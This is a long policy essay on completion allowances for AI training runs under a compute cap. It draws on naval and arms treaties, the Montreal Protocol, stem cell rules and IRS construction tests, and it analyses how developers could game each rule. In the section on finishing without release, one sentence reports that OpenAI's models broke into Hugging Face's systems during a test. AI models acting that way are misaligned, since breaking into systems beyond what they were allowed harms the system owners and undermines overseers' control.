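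If a cap is meant only to slow development, for instance to give regulators time to catch up, a few more large models are acceptable, and the stronger concern is treating companies and countries equally. Graetz often prefers a delayed start to an exemption. A 30-day delay would let Run A finish and apply the same date to everyone, though other developers could also train above the cap until then.

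The case for finishing is strongest when the cap's purpose is unrelated to the model's capabilities. If legislators wanted to save electricity, they could compare the electricity a run still needs with the value of the finished model. A complete run at 580 megawatts uses about 2.1 terawatt-hours. Run A needs only another 0.4 terawatt-hours and should probably finish, while Run C needs almost as much as a new run and should probably stop.

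If the cap were meant to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, even Run A's developer would have a poor claim to finish, because it would end up with a model trained on three times the compute that any newcomer could lawfully use.

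## Completion allowances: how far an unfinished run may go

A government can let a run finish even if the developer has no right to finish it, for example to persuade another country to sign a treaty. It must then decide how much further the run may go and on what terms. Governments have made similar decisions about battleships, missile launchers, chemical factories and stem cells, and their rules show where such exemptions tend to go wrong.

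### Half-built battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided naval power. On 12 November, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). Under his plan, the United States would scrap 15 unfinished capital ships, although it had already spent more than $330 million on them and some were over 80% complete. Britain would stop work on four ships, and Japan would scrap seven, including two for which it had only gathered materials.

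Hughes was more lenient with submarines, aircraft carriers and smaller surface warships. He proposed letting countries complete any whose keels they had laid by 11 November, the day before he spoke, so nobody could start one in response to his speech. He also wanted to stop countries from making hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement ship before authorising the ship, so that a navy couldn't do much of the work before the official start.

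The Washington Naval Treaty (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, HM Stationery Office, 1924) named the capital ships each country could keep. With a few exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, "built or building". They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping them. A ship was not exempt just because it was nearly complete. The battleship USS Washington was about three-quarters built, but the US Navy struck it from its register two days after the signing and later sank it as a target. A developer that only has to stop training loses less than these navies did, because it keeps its checkpoint.

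The main dispute was over the Japanese battleship Mutsu. Hughes had listed it as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, according to a November 1921 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of digitised newspapers. That would have put Mutsu in the same position as the American battleship California, which Hughes proposed to keep. But a dispatch from Tokyo on 29 November, also in Papers Past, says the navy commissioned Mutsu "on Thursday", apparently 24 November, twelve days after Hughes's speech. The reports conflict, and the commissioning date was a poor test anyway, because a navy decides when to commission its ships, just as an AI developer decides when to call a model finished.

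Japan refused to give up Mutsu. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Hughes responded that the United States and Britain would then have to build too. The United States completed two battleships, Colorado and West Virginia. Hughes had first suggested USS Washington as the second, but switched to West Virginia because the country had spent more on it. Britain had no comparable unfinished ships, so it was allowed to build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. The ships Britain was counted as giving up included four larger ones it had ordered shortly before the conference, apparently as bargaining chips that its Treasury never meant to pay for.

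One nearly finished ship therefore led to four more. In exchange, the countries scrapped two older American ships, four older British ones and the Japanese Settsu, which Hughes had originally expected Japan to keep. These exchanges raised America's permitted tonnage by 5% and reduced Britain's by 4%, so the balance between the navies changed little, but the new ships were more powerful than the old ones.

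Exempting one AI run could lead other countries to demand exemptions too. If one country insisted on finishing Run A, a second might insist on finishing Run C, and a third with no run in progress might ask to start one of the same size. The three exemptions would add 0.6, 2 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap, so the first would account for only about an eighth of the extra compute.

The treaty also let each country convert two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped, finished or not, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The stated reason was to save money. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into carriers of about 36,000 tons each. Its navy justified the excess by citing a clause that let existing ships add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines. Japan converted Akagi and Kaga. In 1922 most admirals regarded carriers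 as supporting vessels, but by 1941 they were among the most important warships afloat, and both Japanese conversions took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A government might similarly let a developer turn a half-trained checkpoint into a specialised model, perhaps for medicine, but it should not assume that the permitted use will remain the less dangerous one.

Another exception in the HM Stationery Office text let Britain finish new armour for the battlecruiser Renown, work that it had begun and then suspended. Legislators would similarly need to decide whether developers could finish a run that was on hold on the cutoff date. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for example, may have been on hold in August 2026.

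The agreement survived the concessions. In the London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the countries also gave up their rights to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Japan then withdrew, and the limits ended after 1936.

### Missile launchers and submarines

In 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze parts of their nuclear forces for five years (*Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972, text published by the Federation of American Scientists). Neither country could start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement let them finish launchers "under active construction" on 26 May, the date of signature.

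Using two dates left a gap of five weeks. A launcher begun on 10 June would have started before the ban on new construction but too late to qualify for completion. A further understanding seems to close the gap, because both countries promised not to do anything after signing that the agreement would prohibit once in force. A compute cap could avoid this problem by using one date for both rules. The word "active" was also undefined. If work at a site had stopped for the winter, the two sides could have disagreed about whether the site counted as active.

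For submarines, the negotiators agreed on a protocol that counted missile launchers on vessels still being built as well as those in service. It put the existing total at 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. The United States could go up to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by retiring one older launcher for each one they added. They had to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began its sea trials, so neither country could operate the new submarine for years before giving anything up.

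Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whose unfinished submarines counted. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more if America's allies exceeded the number they had in service or under construction on the date of signature. The United States rejected this claim twice. It also stressed that the ban on concealment applied to sites for fitting out submarines, because each country used its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other. Unlike a half-built silo, a half-trained model can't be identified in a satellite photograph, because a data centre looks the same from above whatever it is used for.

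The freeze did limit what the Soviet Union could build. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, an American briefing document, projected that without it the Soviets could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, while the agreement allowed 62. But negotiators had limited launchers and not the number of warheads on each missile. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* gives this as a main reason the agreements failed to slow the deployment of offensive weapons. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness, because developers can still improve their training methods or spend more compute on using the finished model.

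The agreement allowed the countries to increase the dimensions of their existing silos by 10–15%. If that applied to both width and depth, a 15% increase would enlarge the volume by 52%. Small increases in model size and training data compound in the same way, so a limit for an AI run should apply directly to total FLOP.

### Factories and stem cells

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its first limits used each country's 1986 production as a baseline. Article 2(6) let an industrialised country add a factory's output to that baseline if the factory was under construction, or contracted for, before 16 September 1987, the day countries signed the treaty. The country's legislation also had to provide for the factory before 1 January 1987. These conditions suited the Soviet Union, which was building to a five-year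 plan.

The second date made the exemption much harder to exploit. A government could have rushed to sign a contract in the last weeks of negotiation, but the law had to have been passed the previous year. The country also had to complete the factory by the end of 1990, and the extra production could not push its annual consumption of the chemicals above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The exemption did not protect the new factories from later cuts. If a country had produced 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and a new factory added 10,000, its baseline would rise to 110,000, and a 50% cut would leave it with 55,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, so a new factory had only a few years of ordinary use. (Russia missed the deadline and ended production in 2000.) Similarly, a government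 could let a developer finish a model without promising that the developer may use it indefinitely.

The American rule on stem cells had a much looser condition. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if they came from existing lines, which are populations of cells that scientists can keep growing. The National Institutes of Health, the agency that funds most such research, required scientists to have begun deriving the line before 9 p.m. Eastern time that evening, the time of the speech, but not to have finished. The embryo also had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without payment. The rule restricted federal funding but did not ban privately funded work.

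Because the cutoff coincided with the announcement, scientists could not rush to qualify. But some of the work that counted as begun was at a very early stage. Bush spoke of more than 60 stem cell lines, and the agency's registry eventually listed 78 eligible derivations, yet only about 21 became available to researchers. Some of the others were frozen cells that nobody had grown into a stable line. Critics argued that the government had greatly overstated what scientists could use. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. A list of AI runs begun before a cutoff date could similarly overstate how many finished models to expect.

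### Five rules applied to the same three runs

A completion allowance for AI could cover every run that has begun, as with the stem cells, or set a completion date, as with the ozone factories. It could also be a fixed quantity of compute. The table compares five rules for the three invented runs, which had used 2.4, 0.8 and 0.1 × 10^27 FLOP on the cutoff date. It assumes that each cluster keeps its original speed and that developers may train up to the cap of 10^27 FLOP under all five rules. The table's figures are in units of 10^27 FLOP.

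| Rule | Run A ends at | Run B ends at | Run C ends at | Total compute above the cap after the cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full completion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Completion only if half the planned total is spent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A further 30 days | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A further 10% of the compute spent | 2.64 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

The last column counts only compute that the cap would otherwise have prevented. Under full completion, for example, Run B contributes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, because it could have gone from 0.8 × 10^27 to 1 × 10^27 without an allowance. Run C gains nothing from the 30-day allowance, because it would have used only 0.7 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of it and may continue to the cap anyway.

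These totals depend on how far along the three runs are. If the cutoff date instead fell at a random point in each 150-day run, three such runs would use an average of 4 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap under full completion, 1.1 × 10^27 under the half-spent rule, 1.2 × 10^27 under the 30-day rule and 0.36 × 10^27 under the 10% rule. On average, the 30-day rule therefore allows only slightly more compute above the cap than the half-spent rule, although it looks considerably worse in the table.

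A second, higher ceiling is another option, but it mainly helps the runs that have made the least progress. With a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Run A would gain 0.1 × 10^27 FLOP, while Runs B and C would each gain 1.5 × 10^27. A ceiling high enough for Run A to finish would let all three finish.

### How developers could stretch each rule

**No allowance** is the hardest rule to get around, since Run A must stop and the other two must stay within the cap. Run A's developer might still use the checkpoint's outputs to train a new model with 10^27 FLOP, which is lawful unless the compute used to produce those outputs also counts. Critics can object that the rule is hardest on the developer closest to finishing, because Run A stops without a cooldown or any post-training. However, averaging its checkpoints could make up for much of the missing cooldown, and regulators who think models above the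 cap are dangerous will see little reason to let the developer make this one more useful.

**Full completion** lets a run continue to its planned total. If nobody recorded that total before the cutoff date, Run B's developer could decide afterwards to continue to 10^28 FLOP, another 460 days at its current speed. A filed total prevents this, but developers who expect the rule will probably file the largest plausible total. Even with honest plans, the three runs would use 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap, about nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Supporters can answer that full completion treats the three developers alike and ends within 145 days, but this answer is weak if the cap exists to prevent a catastrophe.

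The **half-spent rule** has a different problem because its cutoff is sharp. A run that has just passed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP may double its compute, while a run one training step short of that must stop at once. A single chip failure could determine whether a run qualifies. Any eligibility threshold has this problem to some extent, and a low one would exempt runs that have barely begun. Legislators could soften the cutoff by letting the allowance grow gradually with the share of compute already spent, but they would still need a reliable way to measure that share.

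The 30-day rule encourages developers to add chips. If each developer doubled its cluster on the cutoff date, Run A would finish in 15 days, Run B would reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP and Run C would reach 1.3 × 10^27. Together they would use 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap instead of 1.0 × 10^27. To finish within the 30 days, Run B would need about 2.1 million H100-class chips, or about 3.7 times its original number, and Run C would need about 2.8 million.

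Few developers could find that many chips, and training on a much larger cluster is difficult in practice, but doubling the number of chips is more realistic. A large AI company could move chips over from serving customers. It could also raise utilisation, and going from 40% to 60% would take Run B to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP without any new chips. Legislators could prevent this by adding a compute limit to the deadline, so that an exempt run must stop after, for example, 30 days or 6 × 10^26 FLOP, whichever comes first. The deadline would still make the rule easy to enforce, because every exempt run would have to end by a known date.

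The 30 days are useful even for Run B, which ends at less than half its planned total. The developer knows the end date from the start and can reserve time for a cooldown and post-training, so it would still have a usable model.

**The 10% rule** gives Run A 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 12 days. A cooldown using all 12 days would make up 9% of the lengthened run, which is between the shares that worked well in Hägele and colleagues' longer and shorter experiments. Runs B and C can fit a cooldown under the cap and gain nothing from the rule. The developer has some incentive to inflate its figure for compute already used, since every 10 FLOP added to it raises the allowance by one. It might want an abandoned branch to count when regulators calculate the allowance but not when they calculate the model's total, so regulators should use one method for both.

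The larger difficulty is that 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP is six times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If Run A's developer spent it on reinforcement learning instead of a cooldown, the model could become much better at coding or long tasks. Legislators could restrict the allowance to a cooldown on a fixed schedule. But post-training also helps make a model safe, and without it the developer would have a powerful text predictor that it could not properly teach to refuse dangerous requests. A small, separate allowance for safety training might help, though inspectors would have trouble distinguishing safety training from training that also improves the model's skills.

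### Requiring developers to declare their runs

Whatever rule it chooses, a government could require developers to declare their runs by a deadline and treat any undeclared run as new. The Washington treaty's lists of named ships are a useful model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites them as a precedent for its limits on training but includes no list of runs.

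Other countries cannot observe a checkpoint as they can a battleship's hull, so each entry would need to include the filed plan and a digital fingerprint of the latest checkpoint. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that the developer had continued from the declared checkpoint, and the developer would not have to publish the model's parameters. The fingerprint would be evidence that the run began by the cutoff date only if an outside body received it by then.

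Developers may object that declaring a run reveals their plans to rivals. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the international agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. If it found one, it would share enough information for other countries to judge the case. A similar rule could work for a completion allowance, though a few competitors would probably guess a good deal about a developer's plans from the length of an exemption alone.

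The government could also limit the total extra compute across all developers, much as the Montreal Protocol set a ceiling on consumption per person. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and the three developers need 4.6 × 10^27 to finish. If the government divided the compute in proportion to need, nobody would finish, and Run A would receive only 1.3 × 10^26. Serving the smallest need first would let Run A finish and leave 4 × 10^26 for the others. The developers would have to know the order in advance, or each might train on the assumption that it would come first.

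### Inspecting and testing an exempt run

Once a run has an exemption, inspectors need to check that it stays within the terms. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets inspectors of smaller permitted runs see the code and data, ask for checkpoints, and approve small changes to the training in advance. Inspectors could use the same powers to check that Run A was doing a cooldown, since the code and logs would show whether the learning rate was falling.

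Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring is available. If inspectors take three weeks to reach the cluster, a 30-day exemption will be mostly over before they can check anything. The government could make the developer wait until inspectors arrive and start the 30 days then. Run A's developer would lose little by waiting except the use of its chips for the run.

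Inspectors could also test the model before each further stage. Run A's remaining 6 × 10^26 FLOP could be split into three ten-day stages, with a week of testing after each of the first two. The run would then finish in 44 days instead of 30, so a deadline would have to allow for the tests. The treaty draft similarly lets the agency pause a permitted run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour until the agency considers it safe to continue, but the draft does not define "worrying". Before spending another $280 million on a ten-day stage, a developer would want to know the test and the pass mark.

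Testing a half-trained model is also difficult. Before post-training, it may be unable to follow instructions or use software tools, so it may seem less capable than it will become. Testers could briefly post-train a copy and test that, but a pass would show only that they had not found a dangerous ability with the methods they tried. Test results can therefore justify stopping a run more convincingly than they can show that it is safe to continue.

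### Finishing without releasing the model

A developer could be allowed to finish a run on condition that it does not release the model. The Washington treaty had a loosely similar rule that let each country keep one capital ship as a gunnery target, after removing most of what made it useful in war. France and Italy could also keep some older ships for training, without their armoured command posts.

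A condition barring release would prevent customers from misusing the finished model, while letting the developer study it or wait for the law to change. But the developer could still use the model to write code, design its successors, or generate training data for a smaller model that it is allowed to sell. An unreleased model can also cause harm by itself, as OpenAI found when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A serious version of this condition would therefore also restrict internal use and require strong security for the parameters.

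That would remove most of the commercial reason to finish. If Run A's developer could earn nothing from the model for several years, it might not want to spend another $830 million on the run. A government might still want the run to finish so that researchers could study a large model under supervision. In that case, it would be fair for the government to pay some of the cost.

### Making developers give something up later

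The last kind of condition requires the developer to make a later run smaller in exchange for the exemption. Run A would use 6 × 10^26 FLOP above the cap after the cutoff date, so its developer's next model might be limited to 4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27. Under full completion, Runs B and C would each exceed the cap by 2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to use up the entire limit for two later models.

A lower limit on the developer's next run would be easy to evade, because a compute cap normally applies to each model and does not limit how many models a developer trains. Run A's developer could do a small, worthless run to satisfy the condition and then start another at the full 10^27 FLOP. To close this loophole, the lower limit would have to apply to everything the developer trained during a set period. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a developer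 limited to 4 × 10^26 FLOP would be about ten months behind rivals training at the cap. That is a substantial disadvantage, although the developer would have the larger exempt model in the meantime.

Regulators could ask for something in return sooner, as the arms treaties did. Under the SALT agreement, the Soviet Union could not wait until long after replacement launchers were in service to dismantle the old ones. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States had to dispose of the battleships Delaware and North Dakota once its two exempt ships were complete. Regulators could similarly require an AI developer to withdraw an older model when it finishes the exempt one. This would do little to reduce risk if the old model was much weaker, just as scrapping old battleships did not offset the strength of the new ones. A temporary limit on the developer's later runs would be a more meaningful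 sacrifice, if regulators could still enforce it after the exempt model was finished.

To make enforcement easier, the government could keep some control over that model until the developer had met its obligations. For example, it could permit commercial use for a few months at a time and renew the permission only if the developer's later runs stayed within the lower limit. If the developer broke the terms during the exempt run, it could lose the rest of its allowance and have to delete every checkpoint made after the cutoff date. Run A would then return to 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, where it would have been with no allowance. Its developer should therefore face a fine as well, or cheating would leave it little worse off than obeying a strict cap from the start.

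## Compute already spent as a test

A spent-compute test would give a run a completion allowance only if the developer had used enough compute on it by the cutoff date. This would exclude runs that had started only nominally.

### A fixed amount or a share of the plan

"Enough" can mean a fixed amount, such as 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or it can mean a share:

share spent = FLOP used by the cutoff date / planned total.

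Either version of the test makes it expensive to start a run only to pass it. The first step of a hypothetical run takes 13 seconds, but reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 25 days and costs about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reaching half of the planned total takes 75 days and costs $2.1 billion. Even a 5% threshold would take more than a week to reach and cost about $210 million.

Compute is also a reasonable measure of what a developer has invested. Erben and colleagues give its correlation with cost as one reason to use it in regulation. The measure leaves out spending on salaries, data and any data centre built for the run, but outsiders can estimate compute without seeing the developer's accounts.

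A fixed threshold measures what the developer has already spent, which is no reason to continue a run. A threshold set as a share of the planned total measures how close the run is to finishing, so it seems more useful in that respect, but it ignores the run's size. A run halfway to 10^28 FLOP passes a 50% test with 5 × 10^27 FLOP still to go, while Run B fails with less than half as much left.

### The developer supplies the denominator

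The planned total is what the developer says it intends to use. Run B has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 27% of its planned 3 × 10^27. If its developer restates the plan as 1.5 × 10^27, the share rises to 53% and the run passes a 50% test, although nothing about the model or its training has changed.

The obvious remedy is to hold the run to its declared total, so that Run B's developer can't qualify with the smaller plan and then train to 3 × 10^27 FLOP anyway. The developer may still want to declare the smaller plan, because without an allowance it must stop at 10^27. Halving the plan to 1.5 × 10^27 would let it use 5 × 10^26 FLOP more than the cap permits. It could declare as much as 1.6 × 10^27, twice what it has used.

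Run C's developer gains nothing this way, because to pass it would have to declare a total of no more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the cap. If declared totals are binding, a 50% test therefore lets any run that has used more than half the cap continue to twice its compute so far. In effect, the test sets a fixed threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the required share multiplied by the cap) and limits each qualifying run's total.

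Legislators could keep Run B out by judging each run on the plan filed at its start and ignoring later reductions. This would have an odd result if another developer had also used 8 × 10^26 FLOP but had planned from the first day to stop at 1.5 × 10^27. That run would qualify and Run B would not, even if Run B's developer now accepted the same limit and ended with much the same model. The stricter rule is still easier to defend, because a plan made before anyone proposed a cap is less likely to be tailored to the test.

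The declared total also has to be exact. With the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts for AI Act estimates, a developer could declare 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, use 3 × 10^27, and pass a 50% test after using only about 38% of its real total.

### Runs that pass may already be above the cap

A run with a planned total of P passes a 50% test once it has used P/2. If P is more than twice the cap, the run has already exceeded the cap by the time it passes. The invented runs pass on day 75, at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 25 days after they cross the cap. A run with a planned total of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would pass at 7.5 × 10^26, below the cap.

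The test therefore favours developers that already have, or are closest to having, the kind of model the cap is meant to prevent. Run A may continue to three times the cap because it is already at 2.4 times. Run C, which has the weakest checkpoint of the three, must stop at the cap.

Supporters of the test could answer that Run C's developer can still lawfully finish a smaller model, while Run A's cannot lawfully train for another day. Run A also needs much less extra compute. Like other arguments for letting a run finish, these matter if the cap is meant to slow development, but not if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

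A lower share would let runs qualify earlier. With a 20% test, the invented runs qualify on day 30, at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and only runs planned at more than five times the cap must exceed it first. But the lower share also lets Run B finish, which adds 2 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap. Under a much stricter cap of 10^25 FLOP, the invented runs would still exceed the cap before qualifying, because even 5% of one is 15 times the cap.

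### What counts as spent

A test based on compute already spent gives developers a reason to report a high figure, at least for the period before the cutoff date, whereas laws that impose duties based on compute encourage them to report a low one. Developers could try to count the compute used for failed attempts, trial runs, generating data with other models and training those models.

Suppose that, before Run B began, its developer used 10^26 FLOP on trials, 2 × 10^26 on a failed first attempt and 4 × 10^26 on generating synthetic training data. The table is in units of 10^27 FLOP.

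| Counting method | Spent | Planned total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current run only | 0.8 | 3 | 27% |
| Earlier work added to both figures | 1.5 | 3.7 | 41% |
| Earlier work added only to compute spent | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

Erben and colleagues propose a rule for the AI Act that would settle most of these cases. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and computation whose output depends on the model's current state. Trials and discarded branches do not count. Nor does reusable synthetic data, because another developer could train on the same data. (They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data.)

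The second part of the rule matters for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it. The compute used to choose moves counts because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far. A language model in reinforcement learning also produces many attempts at each task, and counting only the parameter updates would miss the compute used to produce them.

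A teacher model, whose outputs help to train a new model, could distort the test most. Suppose Run C learns from a teacher that took 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. If the teacher's training counts towards both figures, Run C has used 3.1 × 10^27 of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 52%, after five days. Erben and colleagues propose a safer rule for this test, which would count only the compute used to run a finished teacher, and only where its output is specific to the new model. A legislature might reasonably count the teacher's training towards the cap, to stop developers from evading the cap through distillation, but that training shouldn't help a new run qualify as old.

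Two other parts of their proposal work better for imposing duties than for granting exemptions. The first reduces paperwork by letting developers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. A developer with records for only 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP could therefore claim to have used 1.5 × 10^27. The second excludes discarded branches from the compute count. If a developer finds a fault shortly before the cutoff date, returning to an earlier checkpoint would lower its count and might disqualify the run, so it would be tempted to keep training the faulty model until the date had passed.

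Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning uses little compute and that developers repeat it too often to measure it each time. But if the last 20% of Run A were post-training, the run would count as 100% complete under their method on the cutoff date, with 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training left.

### How measurement error affects a run near the line

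Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and model-based estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and others that put the maximum at a factor of two. That maximum may be too low, because the standard deviation in Erben and colleagues' comparison was 0.68, so a gap one standard deviation above the average would exceed two.

Suppose the test requires 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run has used exactly that much on day 75. If two estimates of its compute differ by a factor of two and the true figure is their geometric mean, one estimate is 1.06 × 10^27 and the other is 2.12 × 10^27. The run would pass on one estimate and fail on the other from day 53 to day 106, which is more than a third of its length. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the uncertain period is still 25 days.

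Averaging the estimates helps, but the choice of average can also decide the result. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. For estimates of 1.1 and 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.56 × 10^27 and the harmonic mean is 1.47 × 10^27, and the run passes with only one of them.

The share of compute spent is less sensitive to such errors, because an error that affects compute spent and compute planned equally cancels out. During pre-training, if the model's size stays the same, this share equals the share of tokens processed. If Run B used all its compute for pre-training, its developer would only have to show that the model had processed 26.7 trillion of its 100 trillion tokens, and nobody would need to know the utilisation of its chips. This method fails if the model grows or the plan includes reinforcement learning.

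The developer must use the same method to calculate the compute spent and the planned total. Suppose two methods gave results that differed by a factor of two. If Run B's developer used the higher result for compute spent and the lower one for the planned total, the run's share would rise from 27% to 53%, the same increase as from halving the plan.

Cautious assumptions can also favour the developer. When chips use several number formats at once and the records cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which is usually the fastest. This may overstate compute, which is the safe error for a law that imposes duties, but here it would credit the developer with training that never took place. Regulators could instead require the lower estimate to pass the test. With a factor-of-two gap between the estimates, an invented run would then qualify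 on day 106 instead of day 75, so the uncertainty would count against the developer.

### The 5% rule for American energy projects

For more than a decade, US tax law has used a test based on the share of a project's cost already spent. Wind farms and some other power projects once had to be in service by a deadline to earn a tax credit. In January 2013 Congress changed the rule so that they only had to begin construction before 1 January 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then had to decide what counted as beginning construction.

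In Notice 2013-29, the IRS (2013) gave developers two ways to qualify. They could start "physical work of a significant nature", such as digging the foundation for a turbine, or they could pay or incur at least 5% of the project's total cost. Planning, getting permits, test drilling and clearing the site did not count as physical work. The 5% could include some design costs but not the cost of land.

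Developers that relied on physical work also had to maintain a continuous programme of construction, while those that relied on spending had to make continuous efforts, which could include signing contracts and getting permits.

Because planned costs are unreliable, the IRS measured spending as a share of the actual final cost. In one of its examples, a developer spends $25,000 before the deadline on five turbines that it expects to cost $500,000. They end up costing $600,000, so it has spent only 4.2%. It may still claim the credit for four turbines, because $25,000 is more than 5% of their combined cost of $480,000. With the same overrun, a power plant that cannot be divided into separate units would get nothing under the 5% route. The IRS's *Clarification and Modification of Notice 2013-29 and Notice 2013-60* (2014) kept this partial relief for projects with several units, provided the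 developer had spent at least 3% of the final cost.

Under a compute cap, the same method with a 50% share would let a run continue to twice the compute it had already used. This suits training because a developer can end a run early and still have a model, whereas a half-built boiler can't be used. Measurement errors also matter less, because they change a run's ceiling rather than whether it qualifies. If regulators overstate Run B's compute by 10%, for example, its ceiling rises from 1.6 to 1.76 × 10^27 FLOP.

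A 5% share would be far too generous unless a filed plan also limited the run. Without one, Run C could continue to 2 × 10^27 FLOP and Run B to 1.6 × 10^28. Such a low share makes more sense for energy projects, because the government was willing to subsidise those that qualified, whereas each mistaken exemption from a cap permits a model that the law is meant to prevent.

A compute regulator also has to set the ceiling on the cutoff date, because if it waited for the final total, any oversized model would already exist. The IRS can wait until a project is in service to check the 5%, since a developer that fails only loses a tax credit.

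### Why the IRS withdrew the 5% route

In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credits for wind and solar projects placed in service after 2027, except those that began construction by 4 July 2026. President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". In response, the IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements for Purposes of the Termination of Clean Electricity* (Notice 2025-42) withdrew the 5% route for wind projects and for solar projects above 1.5 megawatts, which left physical work as the only way to show that their construction had begun.

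The agency gave three reasons: to stop developers from getting around the end of the credits, to prevent manipulation and to ensure that developers had built a substantial part of each project by the deadline. The last reason fits the new rule poorly, because the IRS removed the option of incurring 5% of the cost and kept the option of starting physical work, for which the notice set no minimum amount, so a small start could be enough. Keith Martin, a lawyer in Washington, had earlier judged it easier to start physical work than to incur 5% of the cost (Martin, in *IRS Updates Construction Start Rules*).

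On 6 June 2026 a federal court in Washington struck down the notice as arbitrary and capricious (Bloomberg Government, *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Eliminating Five Percent Safe Harbor*, 2026). The court found that the IRS had not adequately explained its decision or properly considered developers' reliance on the old policy (quoted in pv magazine, 2026). By 9 July the 5% route was back in effect while the case continued, but using it carried some risk (Hall and Krouglov, *Wind and Solar Safe Harbor Survives Court Ruling*, 2026). The ruling came only four weeks before the construction deadline, so for most of the preceding nine months wind developers had to plan as if the route were closed.

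A dispute of that length would outlast any of the invented runs. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the spent-compute test into the statute, because courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard only to agency actions.

The requirement to keep working is worth copying, but with a shorter deadline. A developer that meets the test and then leaves its checkpoint unused for years shouldn't keep the right to finish. Under Notice 2025-42, a project automatically satisfies the continuity rule if it enters service by the end of the fourth calendar year after construction began. Four years is reasonable for a wind farm, but a few months would be enough for a training run.

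The IRS also excuses delays beyond the developer's control, such as severe weather, equipment shortages and safety delays that a government agency requests in writing. A compute rule would also need to excuse pauses that AI developers choose for safety reasons. Otherwise a company that halted training to investigate a security problem, as OpenAI did in 2026, could lose its allowance.

The IRS lets a developer sell a partly built facility without the facility losing its status, but money spent on equipment that the developer sells separately does not help an unrelated buyer qualify. In the IRS's example, the buyer uses $60,000 of equipment in a $1 million facility, which would have met the 5% test if that spending had counted. By analogy, a developer should get no credit for compute that another company used to produce a dataset. If a buyer could finish another company's half-trained model,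 the right to finish it would have a market price.

### Builders who have already spent money

American land-use law has a comparable doctrine called vested rights. In many states, a builder may finish a project despite a new zoning rule if they have already done substantial work or taken on substantial costs in good faith, usually relying on a valid permit.

A leading case is *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco had spent more than $2 million preparing a coastal tract in California for housing when a new law required a further permit. Avco had approval to grade the land but no building permits. The California Supreme Court held that Avco had no vested right to build, however much it had spent, because officials had not yet approved the buildings.

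Courts differ on what makes spending "substantial". Some look mainly at the amount, while others compare it with the total cost of the project. In *Clackamas County v. Holmes* (1973), which concerned a planned chicken-processing plant, the Oregon Supreme Court treated that ratio as one factor, along with the owners' good faith, whether they knew of the proposed zoning, and whether their spending would be useful for another purpose. The owners won, although they had spent only a small part of the plant's cost.

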